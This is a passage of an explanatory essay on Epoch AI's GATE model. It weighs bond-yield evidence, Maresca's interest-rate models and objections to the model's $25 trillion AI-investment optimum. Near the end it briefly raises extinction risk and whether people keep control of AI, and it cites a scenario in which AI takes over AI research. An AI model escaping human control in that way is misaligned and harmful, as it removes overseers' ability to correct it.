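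Under a standard model with one representative household, each release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited plenty) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, these drops add up to 1.5 and 2.9 points, which are hard to accept. A 1.5-point drop would wipe out most of the growth that people normally expect in a rich country. A 2.9-point drop would require investors to have initially believed that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome was at least 2.9%, or roughly 58% over thirty years.

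Andrews and Farboodi call the assumptions behind these figures implausible and consider other explanations. AI profits may go mostly to wealthy people who save much of what they receive, which would push yields down. Faster growth might also make the US government more likely to repay its debts, so that investors accept a lower yield. But the cost of insuring against a US default hardly changed around the time of the releases, which counts against the second explanation.

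The study can show that bond investors respond to AI news, but not what growth they expect. It does weaken the argument that low yields mean AI is distant. If good news about AI lowers yields, yields might be low because investors expect a great deal from AI.

### How growth could accelerate without raising rates

Uncertainty is one possible reason. People who are unsure about their future income save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates. If consumption growth varies randomly from year to year with variance v, the Ramsey rule becomes

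r = β + ηg − ½η²v

This effect is tiny in normal times. With GATE's preferences, it would cancel the effect of expected growth rising from 3% to 23% only if yearly growth had a standard deviation of about 53 percentage points. Consumption would then collapse in some years and more than double in others.

Doubt about whether AI will transform the economy at all is more realistic. It makes interest rates rise less, because people give more weight to an extra dollar in the future where they are poorer. But if the disappointing future still has ordinary growth, rates should be somewhat higher than they would be without AI. AI would push rates below normal only if some savers feared becoming worse off.

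Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built a model in which unequal ownership has this effect. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In Andrews and Farboodi's account of the mechanism, AI shifts wealth towards owners of risky assets such as shares, while other people may gain nothing and see their labour lose value. A translator who owns no shares and expects to lose her job in five years will want to save more, however fast the economy grows. If people like her are the main buyers of safe bonds, their extra saving pushes yields down.

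Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and replied that investors influence prices in proportion to their wealth, so a small group that expected to become very rich would borrow enough to push interest rates up. They also doubted that an economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. The first reply works only if the future rich can borrow freely against their gains and are confident enough of those gains to do so. As for the second, even if nearly everyone did eventually benefit, today's yields depend on what people expect to receive.

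In Maresca's model, the extra return that investors require on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. An economy can therefore have near-zero rates on government bonds and very high required returns on business investment. The two can't differ in GATE, because it has only one household and a single, risk-free future. A company deciding whether to build a data centre would care mostly about the higher return, which is harder to observe than a bond yield.

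A different objection, from the economist Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that growth brings new and better goods as well as more of the old ones. Someone with a disease that is incurable today might value a dollar in 2040 more than a dollar now, because by then it could help pay for a cure. Such a person would save more even while expecting to be rich. Chow and colleagues concede that if new goods keep extra consumption valuable, expected growth would leave interest rates unchanged, although a risk of extinction would still raise them.

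GATE's household consumes a single good, so the model leaves out new goods. Adding them would weaken the interest-rate test, but it would also give the planner a stronger reason to invest, because gains in a rich future would be worth more to the household. New goods would therefore help to explain low bond yields, but they would make the gap between the planner's spending and actual spending harder to explain.

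### Saving to own a share of the machines

An earlier model by the same economist supports the opposite view. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI will one day replace all human workers and that productivity growth will then jump from 1.8% to 30% a year. Households know everything about this future except the date, which their spending cannot change. Their beliefs about the date come from forecasts by Ajeya Cotra or Metaculus users.

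When AI arrives, the income that used to go to workers goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on how much capital it owns at that moment compared with everyone else, and a parameter, λ, sets how strongly. At λ = 0 every household gets the same share, and at λ = 1 a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI income.

| Who gets the AI income | One-year real rate | Thirty-year real rate |
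|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally, Cotra's dates | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Everyone equally, Metaculus dates | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| In proportion to capital, Cotra's dates | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| In proportion to capital, Metaculus dates | 16.34% | 12.47% |

When households expect equal shares of AI income, they save less than usual because they expect to be rich. When they compete for that income, they save about 80% of output at first, which Maresca admits is extreme. Each household tries to get ahead of the others, but because they all save equally, none does, and they all give up consumption without gaining anything. They save far more than GATE's planner invests in AI, even though their savings can't make AI arrive sooner.

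Heavy saving would normally push interest rates down. In this model it lowers the return that capital earns from production, but bond rates stay high because only capital counts in the contest. A bond has to pay enough to make up for the share of AI income that its owner gives up. The assumption that only capital counts is debatable, because someone with a million dollars in government bonds could sell them and buy shares in AI companies shortly before the contest ended. If bonds counted as much as capital, they would need no extra return, and the heavy saving would push their yields down.

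The rows with equal shares are a cleaner comparison with real markets because they leave out the contest and include only the expectation of growth. They imply thirty-year rates of 5.7% to 7.2%. Actual thirty-year real yields are about 3%, close to what the model gives when nobody expects transformative AI. The one-year rate barely changes in these rows because transformative AI is unlikely to arrive within a year.

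### The rise in yields during 2026

Real yields are higher than when Chow and colleagues first wrote. In the United States, the ten-year and thirty-year real yields have both risen by about 1.3 percentage points since the end of 2022. The ordinary ten-year yield, which includes expected inflation, reached 5.34% around the start of October 2026, its highest since 2002. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, shows that most of the increase between February and September came from real yields rather than expected inflation.

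Analysts disagree about how much AI has contributed to the recent rise in long-term yields. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the rise to AI, mostly through expectations of faster growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They consider inflation and government deficits more important. Yasmin's *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Private Bank also thinks investors may be anticipating a productivity boom.

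AI companies' borrowing could raise yields even if bond investors expected no extra growth. The largest of them sold $121 billion of bonds in 2025 and were on course to sell far more in 2026. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US Federal Reserve, has said their competition for capital is partly why rates are up (Roytburg (2026), in *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*).

Two falls in confidence about AI gave conflicting evidence. In mid-October, an AI scare raised fears about growth, and the ten-year yield dropped by 0.09 percentage points in a day despite two reports of high inflation (Yardeni, 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). In early November, investors sold AI shares over worries about data-centre permits and regulation, but long-term yields hardly moved. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) concludes that government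 debt is behind the rise in yields. One day and one week of trading are too little to settle the matter, and worries about permits might not change investors' expectations of growth over thirty years.

### What belief would fit these yields

We can still work out what investors would have to believe if AI explained a given part of the rise. Suppose there is some chance that, by the time a bond pays out, AI will have made everyone so rich that an extra dollar is worthless to them. A 25% chance of this lowers the bond's value today by 25%. For a bond that makes a single payment after T years, a chance p raises the yearly yield by

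−ln(1 − p) / T

The same formula applies to a chance of extinction. If AI makes people only moderately richer, the yield rises by less, so the table gives the largest possible increases.

| Chance that AI makes an extra dollar worthless | Rise in ten-year yield, in percentage points | Rise in thirty-year yield, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
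| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23 | 7.7 |

If AI caused the whole rise in real yields since 2022, investors would have added at least a 12% chance of such a future within ten years and a 33% chance within thirty. If it caused only a fifth of the rise, the minimums fall to about 3% and 8%.

Bond yields are therefore strong evidence that investors don't share the planner's certainty, provided they expect most people to benefit from AI. If they were as certain as the planner, the ten-year yield would be many times higher. Yields are much less useful for distinguishing investors who doubt explosive growth from those who think it quite possible. Raising its probability from 2% to 20% would add less than 0.7 percentage points to the thirty-year yield, about half of the rise since 2022.

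AI spending leaves open whether investors doubt that automation will come or doubt that they will profit from it. Bond yields could in principle help answer this. If competition passes most of the gains on to ordinary customers, a 20% chance of automation should raise ten-year yields by up to 2.2 percentage points, and a 2% chance by 0.2. But if investors expect a few shareholders to keep most of the gains, even a 20% chance might not raise yields at all.

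## Whether the model is wrong or the world invests too little

AI spending and bond yields suggest that investors don't share the planner's certainty, but this evidence can't show whether the planner or the investors are right. Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. They also think its results are some evidence that the world spends too little on AI.

### Forecast, recommendation or upper limit

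The $25 trillion could be a forecast of what the world would spend in 2025, a recommendation about what it should have spent, or an upper limit on what a perfectly informed and coordinated world would want to spend.

Epoch AI does not endorse GATE's default run as a forecast, and the people who built the model expect much slower change. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil guessed that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045, and Besiroglu guessed about five years earlier. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts Erdil's median date for US growth above 5% a year at 2055 to 2060. In GATE, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell and Fradkin gave growth that fast a chance of about one in a thousand, and reading the GATE paper barely changed their estimate.

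Epoch AI's publications are less consistent about whether the figure is a recommendation. The *GATE* announcement treats it as a flaw in the model, but three months later Potlogea and Ho called it the optimal level of investment. The *Epoch impact report 2025* takes a position between the two.

| Publication | Share of world output spent on AI | How it treats the figure |
|---|---|---|
| *GATE* announcement | 20% | An unrealistic prediction |
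| Potlogea and Ho | 24% | The optimum, and some evidence of underinvestment |
| Impact report by Epoch AI | Over 20%, even with uncertainty about how far automation can go | An illustration from a model that still needs calibrating |

The impact report's figure is also higher than the 15% that Potlogea and Ho found when they included uncertainty and the R&D wedge. The report's figure may be for a different year or assume milder uncertainty.

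Potlogea and Ho defend a weak form of the recommendation. They argue that people should become somewhat more confident that AI investment is too low, after weighing the harm that AI might do. They don't suggest that anyone should try to spend $25 trillion.

It would be hard to say who should follow the stronger recommendation. Taking the whole budget from consumption would cut consumption by 31%, and many of the people consuming less would be too old to enjoy much of the reward. GATE's household never ages, and Benzell objects that real people save according to their stage of life.

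The $25 trillion figure is an upper limit, as the third reading suggests, only if everything the model omits would reduce spending, and some omitted factors might increase it. The third reading is appealing because the default planner is certain, controls everything and counts every benefit.

### How wrong the model would have to be

The world could be investing too little even if $25 trillion is far too much. It is investing too little if an extra dollar, on top of actual spending, would bring more than a dollar of benefit.

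The rough calculation used earlier for doubtful automation implies that a planner who gave GATE's scenario a 1.6% chance would spend $381 billion, the amount the five largest firms spent in 2025. At that level of spending, an extra dollar of hardware is worth about $60 to a planner who is certain of the scenario. Together, objections to the model would have to lower the estimated value of extra hardware by more than 98% before actual spending looked high enough.

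The same calculation roughly estimates how much each objection matters. Halving the value of extra hardware roughly halves first-year spending, to about $12 trillion. The dollar figures below that come from this method are approximate, and proper estimates would require changing the model and rerunning it.

The calculation assumes that money can buy more hardware within the year. If chip factories were already running at full capacity, extra spending in 2025 would mostly have raised prices. The underinvestment would then have happened several years earlier, when chipmakers decided how many factories to build.

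### Objections that would lower the planner's spending

*GATE* does not separate manual work from office work, because no one has good measurements of what physical tasks are worth or what robots would need in order to do them. Benzell thinks full automation would mean replacing almost all of today's equipment with a different kind. Fradkin compares this to the switch to electric cars, which is still far from complete.

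First-year spending on AI would be lower if AI could never do more than 30% of tasks without robots. Potlogea and Ho found that a 50% chance of this limit, together with the R&D wedge, cut spending from $25 trillion to about $16.5 trillion. A linear extrapolation from that result gives spending of about $8 trillion for a planner certain of the limit.

AI could still be very valuable without robots, because it may learn office tasks first. Benzell roughly guesses that AI could automate 25% of work without new physical equipment. In GATE, increasing the share of automated tasks from 10% to 25% raises output by 35% if displaced workers move to other tasks and by 20% if they don't. A planner that foresaw the need for robots would also start building robot factories early, so its total investment might fall by less than its AI spending.

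**Data and ideas.** Developers may run short of good training data, especially for physical skills, where collecting it can mean running real machines. If so, extra chips would speed up automation less, and the planner would buy fewer of them and might spend some of the savings on collecting data. Fradkin raises a similar doubt about algorithms, since enough computing power may exist for full automation years before anyone works out how to use it.

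A data shortage matters more for the later tasks than for the first ones. Sevilla and colleagues already allowed for data shortages in their forecast for 2030, when training runs should be large enough to automate about 29% of tasks in GATE. If GATE is right about those tasks, a data shortage would remove the main reason for spending early only if it came sooner than they expect.

**Goods that machines can't make cheaply.** GATE's household consumes a single good. A commenter on the blog post *On not feeling the AGI* argues that the model therefore misses an important constraint on growth, and quotes the economist Dietrich Vollrath's point that people want a mixture of goods. If AI makes some goods very cheap, people spend less of their income on them, and the economy's growth depends increasingly on the others.

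Suppose people always want equal amounts of two goods that cost the same at first. Productivity grows by 50% a year for one and 10% for the other. Total output grows by 27% in the first year but by only 11% in the eleventh, when almost all the work goes into the good with slower productivity growth.

In GATE, the tasks that only people can do already limit output in a similar way, but this limit disappears when AI can do everything. The objection is therefore strongest for goods that people will always want from other people. The policy writer Dean Ball, also quoted in the post, lists giving massages, performing Shakespeare and saying sorry among the things AI will still do worse than the best humans in 20 years.

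Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives an example in which people gradually come to have enough machine-made goods. The value of one more unit of these goods is proportional to e^(−K), where K is the amount people already have. Raising K from 1 to 5 cuts spending on machine-made goods by about 91% relative to spending on a fixed amount of human work. In the extreme case, people spend nearly all their income on human work such as concerts and sport.

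This would lower the planner's spending, mostly by reducing the value of distant automation. It would have less effect on the first 30% of tasks, unless people already have nearly enough of what those tasks produce.

In his review for Epoch AI, Golub gives an example of why the fixed number GATE uses for the strength of bottlenecks might have to change over time. AI that handles routine work makes experienced staff more valuable, but later systems might supervise those staff or replace them. Benzell thinks it is absurd to use the same number for every pair of tasks, and advises users to choose a setting with strong bottlenecks, since a few indispensable tasks could hold back everything else.

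At the strongest bottleneck in GATE's range, automating 30% of tasks raises output by 22%, compared with 51% at the default setting. If later gains shrank in the same proportion, first-year spending would fall to about $10 trillion. The effect of Golub's example is less certain. If AI systems start as assistants and become replacements later, early gains may be smaller than in GATE and later ones larger, which would tend to lower spending in the first year, when the planner gives the most weight to early gains.

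A tax on AI profits reduces how much companies want to invest, but by itself it doesn't change the planner's optimum, because the household that pays the tax also receives the revenue. Such a tax can therefore explain why companies invest less than the model recommends, even if the recommendation is right.

A ban or a delay is different, because society loses the output. *On not feeling the AGI* criticises GATE for leaving out regulatory, legal and social obstacles. According to the post, this means people can't use the model to work out what to expect if AI doesn't take off. Even without a ban, companies may need years to reorganise before AI helps them much.

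If licensing rules and slow adoption delay the gains from three years away to eight, and consumption grows by 10% a year, getting those gains a year sooner is worth 62% less today than it would be without the delay. First-year spending would fall to about $9 trillion, and probably further because chips for running digital workers would wear out while the planner waited. Companies might adopt AI faster if it became much more capable, but laws might not change as quickly.

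None of these objections comes close to removing 98% of the value alone, but several together could. If four independent objections each removed two-thirds of the value that the others left, only 1.2% would remain, and the planner would spend about $290 billion, less than the five firms spent in 2025. The case for underinvestment could therefore fail if several objections are right, although some of them overlap and shouldn't be counted twice.

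### Objections that the model is too cautious

Potlogea and Ho are somewhat reassured that critics attack GATE from both sides. That is a reasonable defence of its growth results, where errors in opposite directions may partly cancel. It is a weaker defence of its results for first-year spending, because AI that improves faster than GATE assumes doesn't always justify buying more chips today.

Some researchers expect AI systems to improve their own algorithms so quickly that they become far more capable without much new hardware. GATE practically rules this out, because extra spending speeds up research so little in the model. To make algorithms 100 times more efficient in one year, the planner would have to spend about 700,000 times the starting software budget. That is $3,500 trillion, more than 30 times world output. Potlogea and Ho say that software progress on this scale would require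 the model's economy to grow by roughly 1,000% a year.

The possibility of a software explosion could raise or lower the planner's early spending on hardware, depending on how much hardware the explosion needs. The planner might spend more in order to start the explosion, and better algorithms would also make every chip it owned more useful. But if algorithms were about to become 100 times more efficient, the planner would need only a hundredth as many chips for the same training, and would be foolish to buy them now at hundreds of times the normal price. If Greenblatt is right about how much computing power research experiments use, software progress may need a lot of chips, which would strengthen the case for buying them early.

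In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt considers GATE's neglect of superhuman AI a fatal flaw. He suggests that such AI might eventually bypass the chip industry with something like nanotechnology. He had spent about three hours on the paper and was unsure whether GATE could represent his view with different settings.

Superhuman AI would make it more valuable to reach advanced systems early, which is a reason to spend more on training. But investors would also have a reason to buy fewer chips now, because superhuman AI would make future chips cheaper. GATE's well-being formula limits the value of reaching advanced systems early, since full automation already brings the household close to the highest possible score. However, the formula leaves out new goods, such as cures for diseases, and these might be the main benefit of superhuman AI.

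**Progress in other technology.** GATE holds all technology outside AI constant. Fradkin gives the example of a factory that makes its existing equipment more productive, without replacing anyone, by using AI to decide when to turn on the heating and cooling. *GATE* acknowledges that leaving out such gains may make its results too conservative. Including them could make growth accelerate without limit, which would be hard to analyse in a model that maximises well-being over time.

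If automating 30% of tasks also made the rest of the economy 10% more productive, the early gains would be worth about 20% more to the household, and first-year spending would rise to around $30 trillion. Progress that would happen without AI has the opposite effect, because it makes the household richer in the future whatever the planner does. At 2% a year, it would reduce the value of gains three years away by about 3%.

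GATE takes its estimate of the computing power needed for full automation from Cotra's 2020 report. That report had a median date of 2050 for AI able to transform the world, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). More recent forecasts rely partly on what AI systems can already do. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses how much AI speeds up coding, and finds that events are moving about 70% to 90% as fast as in AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years.

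GATE's defaults don't fit the fact that AI already speeds up programmers. In the model, AI is unlikely to take on any new tasks before 2028 if the recent pace continues. Yet *GATE*'s appendix cites research suggesting that AI systems in 2023 could do some tasks that older systems could not. This is good evidence that automation starts earlier than the model assumes, but weaker evidence about the last tasks to be automated, which could still take as much computing power as Cotra estimated.

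It is unclear how a lower requirement would affect first-year spending. At the bottom of GATE's range, 10^33 FLOP, the starting stock of hardware could do the training for 30% of tasks in about three months, so the planner would have little reason to spend heavily on speeding it up. But the same stock could run only about 200,000 digital workers on the hardest of those tasks. The planner would still want far more hardware, either to run more workers or to train a system that needed less compute to run. It might spend as much as it would under a higher requirement, but it would see results much sooner.

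### Why investors might fall short of a correct optimum

Even if GATE were right, companies could spend too little because they can't collect enough of the gains. Fradkin guesses that this problem outweighs rival laboratories' tendency to overspend in a race. Investors might also be unable to borrow enough, or might misjudge the opportunity.

**Limits on borrowing.** A company may know that a data centre will pay off and still fail to convince a lender. Chips are also poor security for a loan, because they lose value quickly.

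The planner's budget far exceeds anything that bond markets could provide. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England expects AI-related bond sales by the largest technology firms to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings, which implies a total of about $3.8 trillion. The planner's first-year budget is more than six times that total.

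Borrowing limits would therefore stop private investors long before they reached $25 trillion, but these limits do not explain well why spending was only $381 billion in 2025. Even in 2026, with much more borrowing, the bonds equal less than two-fifths of the five firms' expected capex. The firms could probably have borrowed more in 2025 if they had been as confident as the planner.

The Bank also warns that the scale of AI borrowing makes the world's financial system more vulnerable to setbacks. GATE leaves out this risk because its planner has no debts and can't go bankrupt. If more AI investment raises the risk of a financial crisis, the best level of investment is lower than the level the planner chooses.

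Governments could provide money that private lenders would not. Benzell and Fradkin point out that a national AI project, or large changes in government deficits, could move investment far from what households would choose. But Benzell worries that fast growth would raise interest rates on government debt just as unemployment or an arms race increased public spending.

Many people prefer a bet with known odds to one whose odds they can't estimate, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. Suppose an investor thinks the chance of GATE's scenario is between 2% and 40%. An investor who took the midpoint, 21%, and expected to collect all the gains would spend about $5 trillion. One who planned for the least favourable odds, 2%, would spend about $470 billion.

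Ambiguity aversion could therefore explain most of the gap even if nobody is sure that automation is far away. This aversion may not be a mistake, though. If households also dislike unknown odds, a planner acting for them should be more cautious too, and GATE's optimal investment is too high. The same attitude can increase spending. A search company may build data centres because its worst case is losing its whole business to AI.

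Potlogea and Ho also mention normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that the future will resemble the past. *On not feeling the AGI* describes people who reject fast growth because it sounds like science fiction, or because they would rather not think about what it would mean. It quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who thinks almost no venture capital decisions make sense for someone who expects AGI. Investors might have other reasons for those decisions, such as doubts about which companies will profit.

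Conformity can keep spending low if professional investors worry about looking foolish. A pension fund manager who loses money on the same shares as everyone else will probably keep the job, while one who alone makes a huge bet on AI and loses may not. But conformity can push spending up once a boom begins. The five firms' capex roughly doubled in 2026, and some managers may have been copying their rivals. Conformity therefore explains the low spending of 2022 and 2023 better than it explains the gap that remains.

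Potlogea and Ho don't test any of these explanations, and they admit they can't identify the main cause. Showing that investors are making a mistake would require evidence about how investors decide. The size of the gap isn't enough, because a faulty model would produce the same gap.

### Harms that the planner ignores

Golub argues that slowing AI down might be good for society because of harms the planner ignores, such as biological hazards and political instability. *On not feeling the AGI* describes very fast growth as quite plausible, but only if people keep control of AI and survive.

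At the planner's optimum, the last dollar spent on AI only just pays for itself. Any harm that grows with AI spending therefore makes the best level lower than $25 trillion, even if GATE's economics is correct. How much lower depends on the harm. Suppose faster AI development helped terrorists and added one percentage point to the yearly chance of a pandemic that cost a year of world output. The expected cost would be about $1.1 trillion a year, small compared with the $56 trillion or more that the planner expects from automating 30% of tasks.

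Extinction is different because it would end all future consumption. GATE's formula doesn't specify how much the household values being alive, so a calculation needs an extra assumption. Suppose a year of life at today's standard of living is worth five times what the household consumes in a year. On the model's scale, that year is worth 5, and a year of unlimited riches is worth about 7.2. With GATE's discounting, an endless series of such rich years is worth about 150 today.

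| Benefit of moving faster | Value of getting it one year sooner | Added chance of extinction that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do 30% of tasks | 0.38 | 0.25 percentage points |
| Unlimited riches | 2.2 | 1.5 percentage points |

These thresholds are too high because they leave out the cost of the extra spending. They also depend on how much the planner discounts the future. At the 1.1% rate in DICE-AI, the future counts for so much more that an added risk of less than 0.05 percentage points would cancel the benefit in the first row.

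The result changes if moving faster makes the danger come sooner but doesn't increase it. Suppose advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction whenever it arrives, and otherwise brings unlimited riches. Getting AI a year sooner replaces a year worth 5 with a 90% chance of a year worth 7.2, for an expected value of about 6.5. The planner should still hurry, and would prefer to wait only if the risk were above about 30%.

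The case for spending less therefore depends heavily on whether a slower pace would make AI safer. It might, if developers used the extra time to test their systems and learn how to control them. GATE can't help with this question, because its planner can't spend money on safety. A planner with that option might spend less on chips and more on research into controlling AI.
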